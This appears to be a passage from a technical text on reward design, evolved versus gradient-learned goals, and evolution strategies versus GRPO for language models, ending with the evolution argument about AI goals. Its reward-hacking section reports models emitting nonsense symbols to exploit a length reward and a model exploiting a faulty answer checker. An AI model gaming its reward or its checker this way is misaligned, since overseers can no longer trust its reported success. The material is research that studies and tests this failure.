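Reinforcement learning usually gives an agent the same reward that its designer cares about. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, separated the two. In their set-up the agent learns from a reward function, and a separate fitness function scores its whole lifetime. The optimal reward problem is to find the reward that leads to the highest fitness:

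$$r^*_A=\arg\max_{r\in\mathcal R_A}\;\mathbb E_{E\sim P}\;\mathbb E_{h\sim\langle A(r),E\rangle}\big[\mathcal F(h)\big].$$

$A$ is the agent, including its learning algorithm, and $\mathcal R_A$ is the set of reward functions it can use. Each lifetime takes place in an environment $E$ drawn from a distribution $P$. The agent learns from the reward $r$ and produces a history $h$ of everything it observed and did, which $\mathcal F$ scores. This is the same two-level problem, with the reward function as the meta-parameters and fitness as the outer score. The formula does not specify how to search for $r^*_A$.

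The set $\mathcal R_A$ has to include the fitness-based reward, which the agent receives for exactly the events that raise its fitness. The best reward in the set therefore can't do worse than the fitness-based one, and in some worlds it does far better.

### A bird that hunts for worms

Singh, Lewis and colleagues give an extreme example in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. A simulated bird lives on a 3 × 3 grid whose rows are dead-end corridors. One worm sits at the end of a corridor, and the bird can see it only when standing on it. Once the bird eats the worm, a new one appears in one of the other two corridors. Fitness is the number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps.

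The bird builds a model of the world from experience and plans with it at every step. But the model assumes that the current observation contains everything relevant, so it takes no account of which corridors the bird has just checked. The reward has two adjustable weights:

$$r=\beta_F\,\phi_F+\beta_c\Big(1-\frac1c\Big).$$

$\phi_F$ is 1 when the bird has just eaten and 0 otherwise, and $c$ is the number of steps since it last took the same action in the same place. The second term therefore rewards the bird for taking actions it has not taken recently in that place. The table shows average fitness over 200 environments.

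| Reward | $\beta_F$ | $\beta_c$ | Worms eaten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fitness-based | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None, so the bird moves at random | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The bird rewarded only for eating does worse than one that moves at random. Its model predicts worms where it has found them before, which is the one place the next worm cannot be, so the bird gets stuck.

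With the best reward function, the bird gets about 60 units of reward in a lifetime from eating 409 worms. The novelty term can add almost 0.989 at every step, or close to 9,900 units in all. Judging by these weights, the bird mainly seeks novelty and eats when it comes across a worm. The small weight on eating still matters, because without it the bird would eat a worm it was standing on only by chance.

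### Why a proxy can be the best goal

The bird's inner goal is a proxy for fitness. Even an outer search that maximised fitness perfectly over these two weights would find much the same reward, because seeking novelty makes up for the bird's poor memory.

A proxy reward can also help when a lifetime is short. In the hungry–thirsty world of Singh and colleagues, food is in one corner of a 6 × 6 grid and water in another, and the corners change from lifetime to lifetime. Fitness rises by one for every step on which the agent is not hungry. Water adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. An agent rewarded only for eating would learn to drink first if it had unlimited time, but a lifetime lasts 75,000 steps, and the agent learns faster if the reward also penalises thirst.

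Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, and every one that beat the best fitness-based reward penalised thirst. The best gave −0.05 when the agent was hungry and thirsty and −0.01 when it was only hungry, a thirst penalty of 0.04. The size of the penalty also mattered. Some other rewards kept the agent from being thirsty for much longer, but it then spent too little time eating.

Another of their worlds has two boxes that can hold food. The agent has to open a closed box and eat at the next step, while the box is half-open. In one version, the boxes are empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step lifetime, so nothing the agent does then can raise its fitness. The best reward function still gave a hungry agent a higher reward when a box was half-open (−0.01) than when neither was (−0.05). The agent spent the first half of its life opening boxes, and could find and open them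 at once when the food arrived. When the boxes held food throughout, the best reward function in Singh and colleagues' later results gave a hungry agent 0.1 or 0.2 whenever a box was half-open.

Limited planning is a third reason. Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, used a similar foraging world but let the bird see the worm, and varied how many steps ahead it could plan. The worm was never more than six steps away. Birds that planned fewer than six steps ahead caught more worms when the outer search adjusted their reward. Birds that planned six steps ahead did just as well with their original fitness-based reward as with an adjusted one, so the proxy helped only when the bird couldn't always plan far enough to reach the worm.

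Singh and colleagues cite the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, who argued that if people fully understood how the world worked, evolution would favour those who cared only about their number of descendants. Since people do not, evolution favours those who also care about eating and sex. On this account, desires for things other than genetic fitness are not evidence that natural selection is a crude optimizer. A meta-gradient that solved the same problem for the same limited learner would also produce proxy goals.

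However, the reward is optimal only for a particular agent and range of environments. A strong taste for novelty would probably make a bird with a good memory catch fewer worms. The thirst penalty would be harmful if the water were poisonous.

A proxy can also fail in the environment it came from. Dabney and Barto (2010), in *Gradient Ascent Critic Optimization*, trained an agent to reach a fixed goal in a world of three rooms. At each step they rewarded it with the optimal value of its current state, meaning the fitness it could expect to gain from then on. This value is a good guide to progress, but as a reward it did no better than random negative numbers, because the agent kept circling through high-reward states. Rewarding the agent for increases in the value, in addition to fitness, worked well.

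### Searching for the best reward

Singh and colleagues searched exhaustively, without trying to be efficient, because they wanted to know what good rewards look like. They chose reward values from a limited set between −1 and 1 and tested 3,240 combinations in the hungry–thirsty world and 54,000 in the boxes world. For each reward they also tried several learning rates and exploration rates and kept the best result, so the outer search set these rates as well as the reward.

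Genetic programming is a genetic algorithm whose population consists of small programs. Niekum's *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2010) used it in the hungry–thirsty world to evolve programs that take in the agent's situation and return a reward. With only hunger and thirst as inputs, the best program led to higher fitness than the reward from the exhaustive search. Adding the agent's position raised fitness slightly further. Adding up to four irrelevant inputs slowed evolution only a little.

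The version with two inputs is close to a matched comparison of searches. Hunger and thirst are each present or absent, so a program that depends only on them returns one number for each of the four combinations. Singh and colleagues varied the same four numbers. Niekum attributes the improvement to not being restricted to a grid of values. The evolved reward probably penalised thirst, since every reward that beat the fitness-based one in the exhaustive search did. But Niekum compared the rewards by fitness and did not print the evolved program. The paper also does not name the learning algorithm its agents used.

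According to a longer article by Niekum, Barto and Spector (2010), *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*, such a search should be most useful when environments vary, when they change during a lifetime, and when lifetimes are short. The boxes world, with its late supply of food, also has the last two features.

Dabney and Barto used a full meta-gradient on both of these worlds, with an outer loop that adjusted the reward after each lifetime. In the hungry–thirsty world, the reward started from random negative values and after more than 100 lifetimes did almost as well as the one from the exhaustive search. This took minutes, whereas they expected exhaustive search or a genetic algorithm to take hours.

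In the boxes world, 30 lifetimes of outer training were enough for the meta-gradient to learn a better reward than exhaustive search found. Over 30 test environments, the meta-gradient's reward led to a total fitness of 13,833, compared with 13,374 for the exhaustive search's reward and 11,847 for a simple reward based on fitness. It gained its lead early in each lifetime and later fell behind, because it worked very well in some environments and badly in others. Dabney and Barto attribute this to the outer score, which counted total fitness, so fast learning in a few environments outweighed the losses elsewhere.

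Dabney and Barto's agents learned by SARSA, which differs slightly from the Q-learning that Singh and colleagues used. The best reward depends on the learner, so the comparison favours the meta-gradient, which tuned its reward for SARSA. Agents trained on the two rewards reached similar fitness, but they may have behaved differently. Singh and colleagues found that their agent ran back and forth between the boxes, and argued that this is better in most environments than waiting at one box. Dabney and Barto calculated that waiting is usually better. Counting how often both boxes were open would show which strategy each agent had learned, but Dabney and Barto reported only fitness. They did not print the reward values.

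As usual, the meta-gradients tended to explode or vanish. In the hungry–thirsty world, a lifetime in which the agent never ate gave no gradient, so the outer loop took a random step. A genetic algorithm has this problem less severely, because it can make progress as soon as one member of the population finds food.

Sorg and colleagues also followed a gradient, but adjusted the reward during a single lifetime. Their method rests on the fact that a planning agent turns its reward into behaviour by a known calculation. The value of an action when planning $d$ steps ahead is

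$$Q_d(o,a)=R(o,a)+\gamma\sum_{o'}T(o'|o,a)\,\max_b Q_{d-1}(o',b),$$

where $T$ is the agent's model of what it will observe next. Differentiating this with respect to the reward weights shows how a change in the reward would alter the agent's choices. The outer loop then shifts the weights so as to make choices that led to worms more likely. It differentiates through planning and not through learning, so it is not a meta-gradient in the sense used for the other methods.

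In one experiment, Sorg and colleagues hid the worm, much as Singh and colleagues had done. Adjusting the reward helped at every planning depth, though only slightly when the bird did not plan. With the fitness-based reward, birds that planned did worse than birds that did not. Both results fit the earlier foraging experiment. The weights still cannot be compared, because this bird's moves failed 10% of the time, its reward had an additional novelty term for places, and Sorg and colleagues did not report the final weights.

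Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards For Policy Gradient Methods*, moved from planners to agents that learn a policy, and added a learned reward to the task's own. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019) then applied a meta-gradient across many lifetimes. Each lifetime begins with a new task and a random policy, which trains only on the learned reward. After every few policy updates, the outer loop backpropagates through them and adjusts the reward. A second network estimates how much task reward the agent will collect in the rest of its lifetime, which covers a longer horizon than Learned Policy Gradient's value function did.

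The learned rewards captured when to explore and when to exploit over an agent's lifetime, and they also worked for other kinds of learner. A recurrent network computed them from the agent's history, so they can't be written out as a short table of values.

| Search | Inner learner | World | What the reward could depend on | Reward that emerged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exhaustive | Q-learning | Hungry–thirsty, boxes | Hunger, with thirst or the state of the boxes | Penalty for thirst; bonus for opening boxes |
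| Sampling of two weights | Planner with a learned model | Foraging, worm hidden | Eating, recency of actions | Mostly novelty |
| Genetic programming | Not named | Hungry–thirsty | Hunger and thirst, in some runs also position | Not printed |
| Meta-gradient, whole lifetime | SARSA | Hungry–thirsty, boxes | Features of the agent's situation and action | Not printed |
| Gradient through planning | Planner of limited depth | Foraging, worm visible or hidden | Eating, recency of places and actions; or a separate value for every situation and action | Not printed |
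| Meta-gradient, many lifetimes | Policy gradient | Families of small tasks | The agent's history | A network that guides exploration |

The first and third searches are most alike in what they could adjust, and the first and fourth are most alike in their environments. We can't compare the two goals in either pair, because only the exhaustive search's values were published. The aim of these studies was to find which reward led to the highest fitness, and that did not require knowing whether the searches had found the same goal.

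### Reading a reward correctly

A learned reward function can be misinterpreted even when its values are printed. In the hungry–thirsty world, the best rewards were negative whenever the agent was hungry. These negative rewards mostly serve to encourage exploration, although they look like an aversion to hunger. Singh and colleagues started Q-learning's action-value estimates between −0.001 and 0.001. With a learning rate of 0.1, a reward of −0.05 lowers an action's estimate to about −0.005. Every untried action then has a higher estimate, so the agent tries something else. If the reward were zero, the estimate would barely move.

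Subtracting the same amount from every reward does not change which behaviour is best in the long run, but it can change how quickly a short-lived agent finds it. Two searches might therefore return rewards with opposite signs that favour the same behaviour. It is safer to compare rewards between situations, as Singh and colleagues did with the thirst penalty.

A reward function with enough free values can also be a disguised set of instructions. Sorg and colleagues proved that for any scores $C(o,a)$ we might want an agent to give its actions, the reward

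$$R(o,a)=C(o,a)-\gamma\sum_{o'}T(o'|o,a)\,\max_{a'}C(o',a')$$

makes an agent with unlimited planning arrive at exactly those scores. This holds even if its model of the world is wrong. They tested it with a bird whose model left out the walls between the corridors. The outer search set a separate reward for every combination of observation and action, and birds of every planning depth eventually caught as many worms as possible, although learning took more than ten times as long as with a correct model. In such a bird, a high reward for moving left may only cancel out the mistaken belief that it can walk through a wall. A reward with a few weights on meaningful features, like the first bird's, is much better evidence of a goal.

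### Ackley and Littman's evolved goals

In 1991, David Ackley and Michael Littman described an artificial-life simulation in which evolution set both an agent's goal and its initial behaviour. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt it in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* because the original publication did not include code, learning rates or statistical tests. In their version, agents live on a 100 × 100 grid with plants to eat, trees to hide in and carnivores that hunt them. Agents reproduce if they gather enough energy and die if they run out of energy or health, with no explicit fitness function.

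Each agent inherits two networks, each with a single layer of weights. The evaluation network scores how good the agent's situation is from what the agent perceives, and its weights stay fixed throughout the agent's lifetime. The action network chooses where to move, and learning adjusts its weights from their inherited values. If the evaluation rises after a move, learning makes that move more likely in similar situations, and if the evaluation falls, less likely. When an agent circles through good situations, its evaluation must fall before each return to the top, which weakens the incentive for the circling that trapped Dabney and Barto's agent.

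When the evaluation network has one layer, each input has its own weight, so an experimenter can see from the weights whether an agent values being near a plant or a carnivore. Singh and colleagues point out that this evaluation is more like a learned prediction of reward than a reward itself, because the agent learns from changes in the evaluation, but it still determines what the agent learns to move towards.

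Evolution also sets the agents' starting behaviour, so the evaluation network can become a poor guide to what they do. If agents flee carnivores from birth, it no longer matters much whether they would have learned to. Selection on that part of the evaluation network then weakens, and mutations can turn it into a liking for carnivores without doing much harm. Ackley and Littman called this shielding, and it may also explain the discount factors of the Lamarckian cheetahs.

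Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo ran 4,000 trials of each type of agent, stopping any population that survived for 2,000 steps.

| Agents | Average survival of the population (steps) |
| --- | --- |
| Evolution and learning | 1,075 |
| Learning only | 1,015 |
| Fixed random weights | 905 |
| Random movement | 864 |
| Evolution only | 837 |

Learning helped much more than evolution. Adding evolution to learning gained only about 60 steps, and evolution alone did worse than random movement. Evolution probably needs more than 2,000 steps to shape a useful evaluation network. Replacing both networks with short lists of soft if-then rules raised the average to 1,277 steps. Such rules should be easier to interpret, but Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo measured survival and did not analyse which situations the evolved agents valued.

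### Several goals from one optimizer

*Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) examines the evolved goals. Its agents hunt for food in a world with simulated physics, and they live longer and have more offspring if they eat. Each agent learns from a reward that depends only on how much it eats and how strongly it moves. The rewards started at random values, and the reward for food evolved to be positive. The same evolutionary process produced two groups of movement rewards, one strongly positive and the other slightly negative. When food was too plentiful, the rewards stopped evolving, presumably because agents survived whatever their rewards were.

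The split complicates any comparison between optimizers. An evolved reward and a meta-learned reward could differ because several rewards work about equally well, so an experimenter would have to repeat both searches many times and compare the spread of the results.

No published study from 2026 or earlier appears to have set the same learner's reward with both a meta-gradient and an evolutionary method. The hungry–thirsty world would be an easy place to try it. Exhaustive search, genetic programming and a meta-gradient have all succeeded there, and if the reward depends only on hunger and thirst, each run produces just four numbers to compare.

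## Evidence from ordinary training without an inner loop

Optimizers are easier to compare without an inner loop, because an experimenter can give an evolution strategy and a gradient method the same network, examples and score, with no lifetime to truncate. Zhang and colleagues compared them this way on handwritten digits, and Lehman and colleagues on a simulated humanoid. Researchers have since done the same with language models that have billions of weights.

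These experiments can show whether two optimizers that reach equal scores tend to find different kinds of network. If they do, that is a reason to look for the same difference in an outer loop. The optimizer shapes the network's behaviour directly and there is no inner learner, so the experiments cannot show whether a learner would inherit a different goal.

### Two ways to train a language model on a reward

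The usual gradient method in these comparisons is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). One update works like this:

1. The model writes several responses to the same prompt, picking each word at random according to its own probabilities.
2. A program scores each response, for example 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight responses are correct, the correct ones get about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6.
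4. Backpropagation changes the weights to make the responses with positive values more likely and the others less likely.

Many versions add a penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty is a coefficient $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the two models' output probabilities.

The evolution strategy standardises its scores in the same way, but each score belongs to a perturbed copy of the whole model. With $N$ copies, perturbations $\epsilon_i$ and standardised scores $Z_i$, the update is

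$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}Z_i\,\epsilon_i .$$

Each copy of the model always picks its most probable next word, so all the randomness is in the weights, whereas GRPO samples the words at random. Switching between evolution strategies and GRPO therefore changes how the model explores as well as how the optimizer computes its update, much as switching between MAML and ES-MAML did on the four-corners task.

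### Similar accuracy, distant weights

In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) trained a language model with four billion weights on four tasks, using 200 prompts for each. The tasks were Countdown (combining given numbers to reach a target), mathematics problems, chemistry questions, and yes-or-no questions about a passage. The researchers turned off GRPO's KL penalty so that neither method penalized departures from the original model. The table shows accuracy after training on one task at a time.

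| Task | Original model | GRPO | Evolution strategy, 100 updates | Evolution strategy, 300 updates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Countdown | 20.5% | 74.5% | 75.1% | 78.6% |
| Mathematics | 61.8% | 68.8% | 72.4% | 74.0% |
| Chemistry | 63.4% | 74.9% | 68.1% | 76.5% |
| Reading | 83.7% | 86.6% | 87.2% | 88.1% |

By their estimate, 100 updates of the evolution strategy took 3.7 times as much computation as GRPO, and 300 updates took 11 times as much.

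They then trained the model on the four tasks in sequence, with 100 evolution strategy updates per task, because 300 made it lose much of what it had learned on earlier tasks. After the first task, the evolution strategy had moved the weights a distance of 87 from the original model and GRPO had moved them 1.0. After the fourth, the distances were 173 and 1.84. GRPO left about 88% of the weights almost unchanged, compared with only 2% to 4% for the evolution strategy.

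Despite this distance, mixtures of the two solutions also worked. Hoy and colleagues averaged the two sets of weights in proportions 25:75, 50:50 and 75:25. On every task, the mixtures' accuracy stayed close to or above a straight line between the two solutions' accuracies. If a region of poorly performing networks had separated the solutions, some of the mixtures would have performed poorly.

The evolution strategy changed the model more than GRPO did on tasks it was not currently training on, relative to the change on the current task. The measure for each run was the average KL divergence on the other three tasks divided by the divergence on the current one. This ratio averaged 0.53 for the evolution strategy and 0.23 for GRPO, a factor of 2.34. But there were only three runs, and the evolution strategy's ratio had a standard deviation of 0.41, so the size of the difference is very uncertain.

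The evolution strategy did worse than GRPO on one test outside the training tasks and better on another. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, accuracy fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with the evolution strategy and rose to 78.3% with GRPO. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, accuracy rose by 2.2 points with the evolution strategy and fell by 1.3 with GRPO. So the extra drift did not make the model worse at everything.

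### Why the evolution strategy drifts

Hoy and colleagues explain the distance as a random walk. Suppose that changing the weights in some direction has no effect on the score.

1. The scores then contain no information about that direction, and the update in it is just an average of random numbers. The squares of the standardised scores add up to $N$, so this average has a variance of $\alpha^2/N$.
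2. The random movements at different updates are independent, so their variances add up. After $T$ updates the variance is $\alpha^2T/N$.
3. If there are $d$ such directions, the expected squared distance from the starting weights is $\alpha^2Td/N$.

In their experiment $\alpha$ was 0.00075 and $N$ was 30. If we treat all 4.02 billion weights as irrelevant to the task, the predicted distance after 100 updates is

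$$\sqrt{\frac{0.00075^2\times100\times4.02\times10^9}{30}}\approx87 .$$

The measured distance was 87.3. After 400 updates, the measured distance was 173, compared with 174 from the formula. In a longer test on two models, the squared distance grew 3.6% more slowly than predicted in one and 2.4% faster in the other. Almost all the movement was therefore random drift.

The model can still learn because useful movements add up over many updates, while random ones partly cancel and mostly do not affect the score. A gradient method moves the model much less because the gradient is zero in directions that do not affect the score. With GRPO, the trained model's distance from the original levelled off after about 50 updates.

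The theory explains how far the evolution strategy moved better than how it learned the task. If the evolution strategy had made the same useful changes as GRPO and merely added noise, the cosine of the angle between the two updates would be about 1/87, or 0.011. The measured cosine was about 0.0001 after the first task. That is about six times what two random directions would typically give, so the updates were weakly aligned. But the evolution strategy moved only about 1% as far in GRPO's direction as GRPO did. Either most of GRPO's movement was also unnecessary, or the two methods learned the task in different ways.

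The same drift could affect an inner goal. Suppose an outer loop sets a reward function with a separate value for a situation that never arises in training. A meta-gradient would leave that value unchanged, while an evolution strategy would move it at random. Two learners with equal scores could then behave differently when the situation first arose, although neither optimizer had selected for either behaviour.

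With the settings above, any single value drifts by only about 0.0014 after 100 updates, roughly the size of one perturbation. This would hardly matter for a reward with four numbers, but many small movements could add up in a reward computed by a large network. An experimenter could check whether drift caused a difference in goals by increasing the population, since the squared distance is proportional to $1/N$.

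### Forgetting earlier abilities

Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, found more forgetting in a smaller model. They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on Countdown and tested it on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a short text. With the evolution strategy, Countdown accuracy was close to its maximum after about 200 updates, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling after that and ended about 10% below its best level. With GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable. The evolution strategy moved the weights about a thousand times as far as GRPO did.

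A random walk would produce this pattern, because it continues throughout training, even when there is nothing left to learn. However, GRPO had a small KL penalty in this experiment ($\beta=0.001$) and the evolution strategy had none. The penalty probably isn't the main reason GRPO moved so little, since Hoy and colleagues saw a similar contrast without one. It could still have contributed to GRPO's stability on HellaSwag, the only earlier ability Abdi and colleagues tracked.

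### Reward hacking

Drift concerns behaviour that the score does not measure. Reward hacking is closer to the question of proxies, because the model scores well without doing what the designer wanted. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) uses a formal definition by Skalse and colleagues, in which a proxy reward is hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. Whether a proxy is hackable depends on the two rewards and the available policies, not on the optimizer. The optimizer can only affect whether training leads to such a change.

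Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, reported that an evolution strategy was less prone to reward hacking than GRPO. They trained a model with seven billion weights to give short answers, using the reward

$$R=-\,\big|\,\text{length of the response}-\text{length of the shortest correct answer}\,\big| .$$

There were only two training prompts. One asked for 3 + 5, with "8" as the shortest correct answer. The response "8" earns 0 and "3 + 5 = 8" earns −8. But a meaningless symbol such as "#" also earns 0, because the reward does not depend on whether the answer is right.

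They trained each setting four times for 1,000 updates, then tested the models on eight other simple questions. They tried GRPO without a KL penalty and with ten penalty coefficients between 0.01 and 1. The table shows the settings that reached an average reward above 0.85. The formula cannot give a positive reward, so these figures must be on a different scale, which the paper does not explain.

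| Method | KL penalty $\beta$ | Average reward | KL divergence from the original model | Reward hacking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 0 | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.861 ± 0.614 | Sometimes |
| GRPO | 0.01 | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.354 ± 0.873 | Sometimes |
| GRPO | 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.591 ± 0.811 | None |
| GRPO | 0.0464 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.384 ± 1.187 | None |
| Evolution strategy, $\sigma=0.001$ | None | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.274 ± 0.096 | None |
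| Evolution strategy, $\sigma=0.0015$ | None | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.813 ± 0.212 | None |

With no penalty or the smallest one, GRPO sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols. A larger penalty prevented this. The evolution strategy never produced such strings, although it had no penalty and reached similar rewards. Its results also varied much less between runs.

This is weak evidence for a general difference. Qiu and colleagues do not report how many GRPO runs hacked the reward, and they left the hacked models out of the averages. If one in four GRPO runs hacked the reward, an evolution strategy with the same hacking rate would still have a 10% chance of completing eight runs without hacking. With two training prompts, the result could also depend heavily on the details of the task.

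They offer two explanations. The first is that smoothing would steer an evolution strategy away from a hack that small changes to the weights destroy. Lehman and colleagues demonstrated the preference for robust parameters that this relies on, but nobody has shown that the nonsense answers are fragile in this way. The second explanation is that GRPO picks every word at random, so it is more likely to come across a nonsense symbol and then reinforce it. In that case, the evolution strategy avoided the hack because it never found it.

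Training with a smaller smoothing radius could help separate the two, because hacking should become more common if smoothing prevents it. Qiu and colleagues also trained with $\sigma=0.0005$, but that setting is not among those that passed the reward threshold, and a model that never reaches a high reward has little opportunity to hack it.

The comparison also depends on how GRPO is implemented. On Countdown, with a 1.5-billion-weight model, Qiu and colleagues reported 37.3% accuracy for the evolution strategy and at most 14.8% for GRPO. Abdi and colleagues used the same model and evolution strategy but a different implementation of GRPO, and reported 53.0% for the evolution strategy and 56.4% for GRPO. Their figures are peak accuracy on validation questions, while Qiu and colleagues measured accuracy on a test set after training, but that difference seems unlikely to explain such a large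 gap between the two GRPO results. Models trained with a different implementation might also hack the reward more or less often.

The low KL divergence in the table can be consistent with the forgetting results, because Qiu and colleagues measured it on questions similar to the training prompts. When Hoy and colleagues trained on Countdown alone, the evolution strategy also changed the model less on Countdown than GRPO did, and its larger changes appeared on the other tasks.

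No later study appears to have repeated the reward-hacking test with both methods. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) trained a model with GRPO against a faulty answer checker, a set-up that would suit the test well. The share of answers the checker accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. All five runs showed this pattern, so even a few runs of an evolution strategy could reveal a clear difference. More than half of the accepted answers were already wrong before the GRPO training, so an evolution strategy could not avoid the hack just by failing to discover it. The test would therefore examine the effect of smoothing more directly.

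### Networks found by guessing

The solutions Hoy and colleagues compared were far apart but scored alike. In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) asked whether gradient descent is needed to find networks that do well on new examples. One of their methods, guess-and-check, redraws all the weights at random until the network classifies every training example correctly. It uses no gradient and makes no gradual improvements, so it cannot have an optimizer's bias toward some paths over others.

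The method is practical only for very small training sets. If a random network's answers were like coin flips, about one network in a thousand would classify all ten examples correctly in a two-class training set, and about one in a million would classify all twenty correctly in a set twice that size. On problems small enough for the method, networks found without gradients did about as well on new examples as networks trained by gradient descent.

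One possible reason, called the volume hypothesis, is that most parameter settings that fit the training data also generalise well. If something similar held for inner goals, the learner's goal would depend mainly on the network, the tasks and the score, and little on the outer optimizer, because almost any successful search would find the most common kind of learner.

In slides about their work, Chiang and colleagues note that their tests with more examples do not directly support the volume hypothesis. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) studied guess-and-check in matrix factorization, a simplified model of a neural network. It proved that guess-and-check generalises worse as the network gets wider, and worse than gradient descent in wide networks, but that it improves as the network gets deeper. Even if the two methods found equally accurate networks, those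 networks could still have different goals.

### The same picture from different networks

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, looked inside networks whose outputs were the same. Each network draws one picture by taking a point's position and distance from the centre and returning the point's colour. Since the inputs are just positions, every neuron's output can also be displayed as a picture, which shows how the network builds the final image.

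The evolved networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 images and picked one or more as parents, and a genetic algorithm called NEAT mutated the networks that generated them to make the next 15. One line of descent led to a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues then trained a second network by gradient descent, from random weights, to reproduce that skull. After 100,000 steps the two pictures looked identical.

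The two networks were very different internally. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers, and separate neurons corresponded to features such as the eyes and mouth. Changing certain single weights altered the skull in meaningful ways, such as opening its mouth. The gradient-trained network encoded the two sides separately until its last layer, and changing its weights distorted the picture. The researchers call this disorganised structure a "fractured entangled representation". They found the same contrast with images of a butterfly and an apple.

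Such a difference could matter for a learner because two networks that give the same output for every input may still change differently with further training. A goal that looked the same in both could later become different. Kumar and colleagues studied pictures and did not test goals.

Their comparison also changed much more than the optimizer.

| | Evolved network | Gradient-trained network |
| --- | --- | --- |
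| Starting point | A small, simple network | A full-sized network with random weights |
| Structure | Connections and neurons added over generations, with the type of each neuron also evolving | Fixed, with every neuron connected to the whole previous layer |
| Target | None; people chose images they found interesting | The finished skull |
| Path | A symmetrical pattern, then a face, then a skull | Directly towards the skull |

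Gradient descent had failed to reproduce the skull in all three attempts with the original evolved layout, so Kumar and colleagues converted the evolved network into a standard layered one that performs the same computation, and used that layout for the second network. The second network could therefore represent the well-organised solution. But the two networks still had different histories, because the evolved network acquired symmetry when it was small and kept it as it grew.

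The choice of pictures may also favour evolution. Picbreeder users had already found all three by evolving this type of network, and gradient descent had to copy them. Using pictures from another source would remove that advantage.

An earlier experiment by Woolley and Stanley suggests that the fixed target matters more than the optimizer. They used NEAT to evolve networks towards particular Picbreeder images, without people choosing the parents. These networks had significantly more neurons and connections than the originals, which Kumar and colleagues read as a hint of the same disorganisation. Evolution with a fixed target seems to lose at least some of the advantage. There is no established method for the opposite test, gradient training without a fixed target.

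## An experiment that would test the evolution argument

An experimenter could test part of the dispute about human evolution by changing only the outer optimizer and checking which goal the inner learner learns to pursue. The participants disagree about different things, so a single result could count against some of their positions and be irrelevant to others.

### The argument from human evolution

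Eliezer Yudkowsky gives an influential version of the argument in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded.) It goes roughly like this:

1. Natural selection judged our ancestors only by how well they passed on their genes, but the intelligent brains it produced pursued other things, which usually led to offspring in the ancestral environment.
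2. New technology, including contraception, then broke the link between those things and offspring.
3. Gradient descent also judges a learner by its outward behaviour. It corrects false beliefs, because they cause bad predictions, but it does not correct a goal that agrees with the score on every training case.
4. An AI trained on a score will therefore probably pursue something else, and the difference will show when its circumstances change.

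Yudkowsky expects this of both natural selection and gradient descent. He anticipates the objection that gradient descent has less of an information bottleneck, and answers that human evolution is our only example of an outer loop producing general intelligence. A shorter version of the argument appears in introductory teaching, where *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) uses contraception and our taste for sweet food to explain how a model's own objective can differ from its training objective.

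### Replies to the argument

Quintin Pope's reply is about one learning process nested inside another, and does not depend on the difference between mutation and backpropagation. Pope says evolution shaped a learner and then had no control over what it learned. A brain that updates twice a second makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while natural selection takes one step. When people die, their learning is lost except for what culture preserves. Pope estimates that even if culture preserved only one part in 10,000, it would still advance about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. He attributes the sudden growth of human abilities to culture making up for this waste. AI developers put most of their compute into training one model, so they have no similar waste to recover.

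Pope thinks nesting also explains why people do not pursue genetic fitness. People today learned in modern surroundings from birth, using a reward system that suited ancestral ones, rather than training in the ancestral environment and then moving to a modern one. Pope compares this to an outer loop that searches for a reward function, as in the optimal reward problem of Singh and colleagues. If the reward covers only things that happened to correlate with the outer score, new models trained on it in a different environment may score badly. Researchers therefore already know how to build the situation Pope describes.

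In a discussion of the essay, Pope said that an evolutionary process selecting directly among policies would be roughly gradient descent without the gradients. He thinks a learner's biases come mostly from the loss landscape and from how its parameters map to behaviour. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* notes that Pope does not count the human case as evidence for any side, including his own.

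Other replies identify different causes. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient* does rely on the update rule. A dog breeder has to wait for a useful mutation, whereas gradient descent adjusts every weight on every training example, which should make it better at removing unwanted behaviour. In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist about AI, the optimist points to the amount of feedback. Natural selection provides feedback only on which genes spread, while developers can specify billions of examples of the output they want, which leaves fewer ways to score well.

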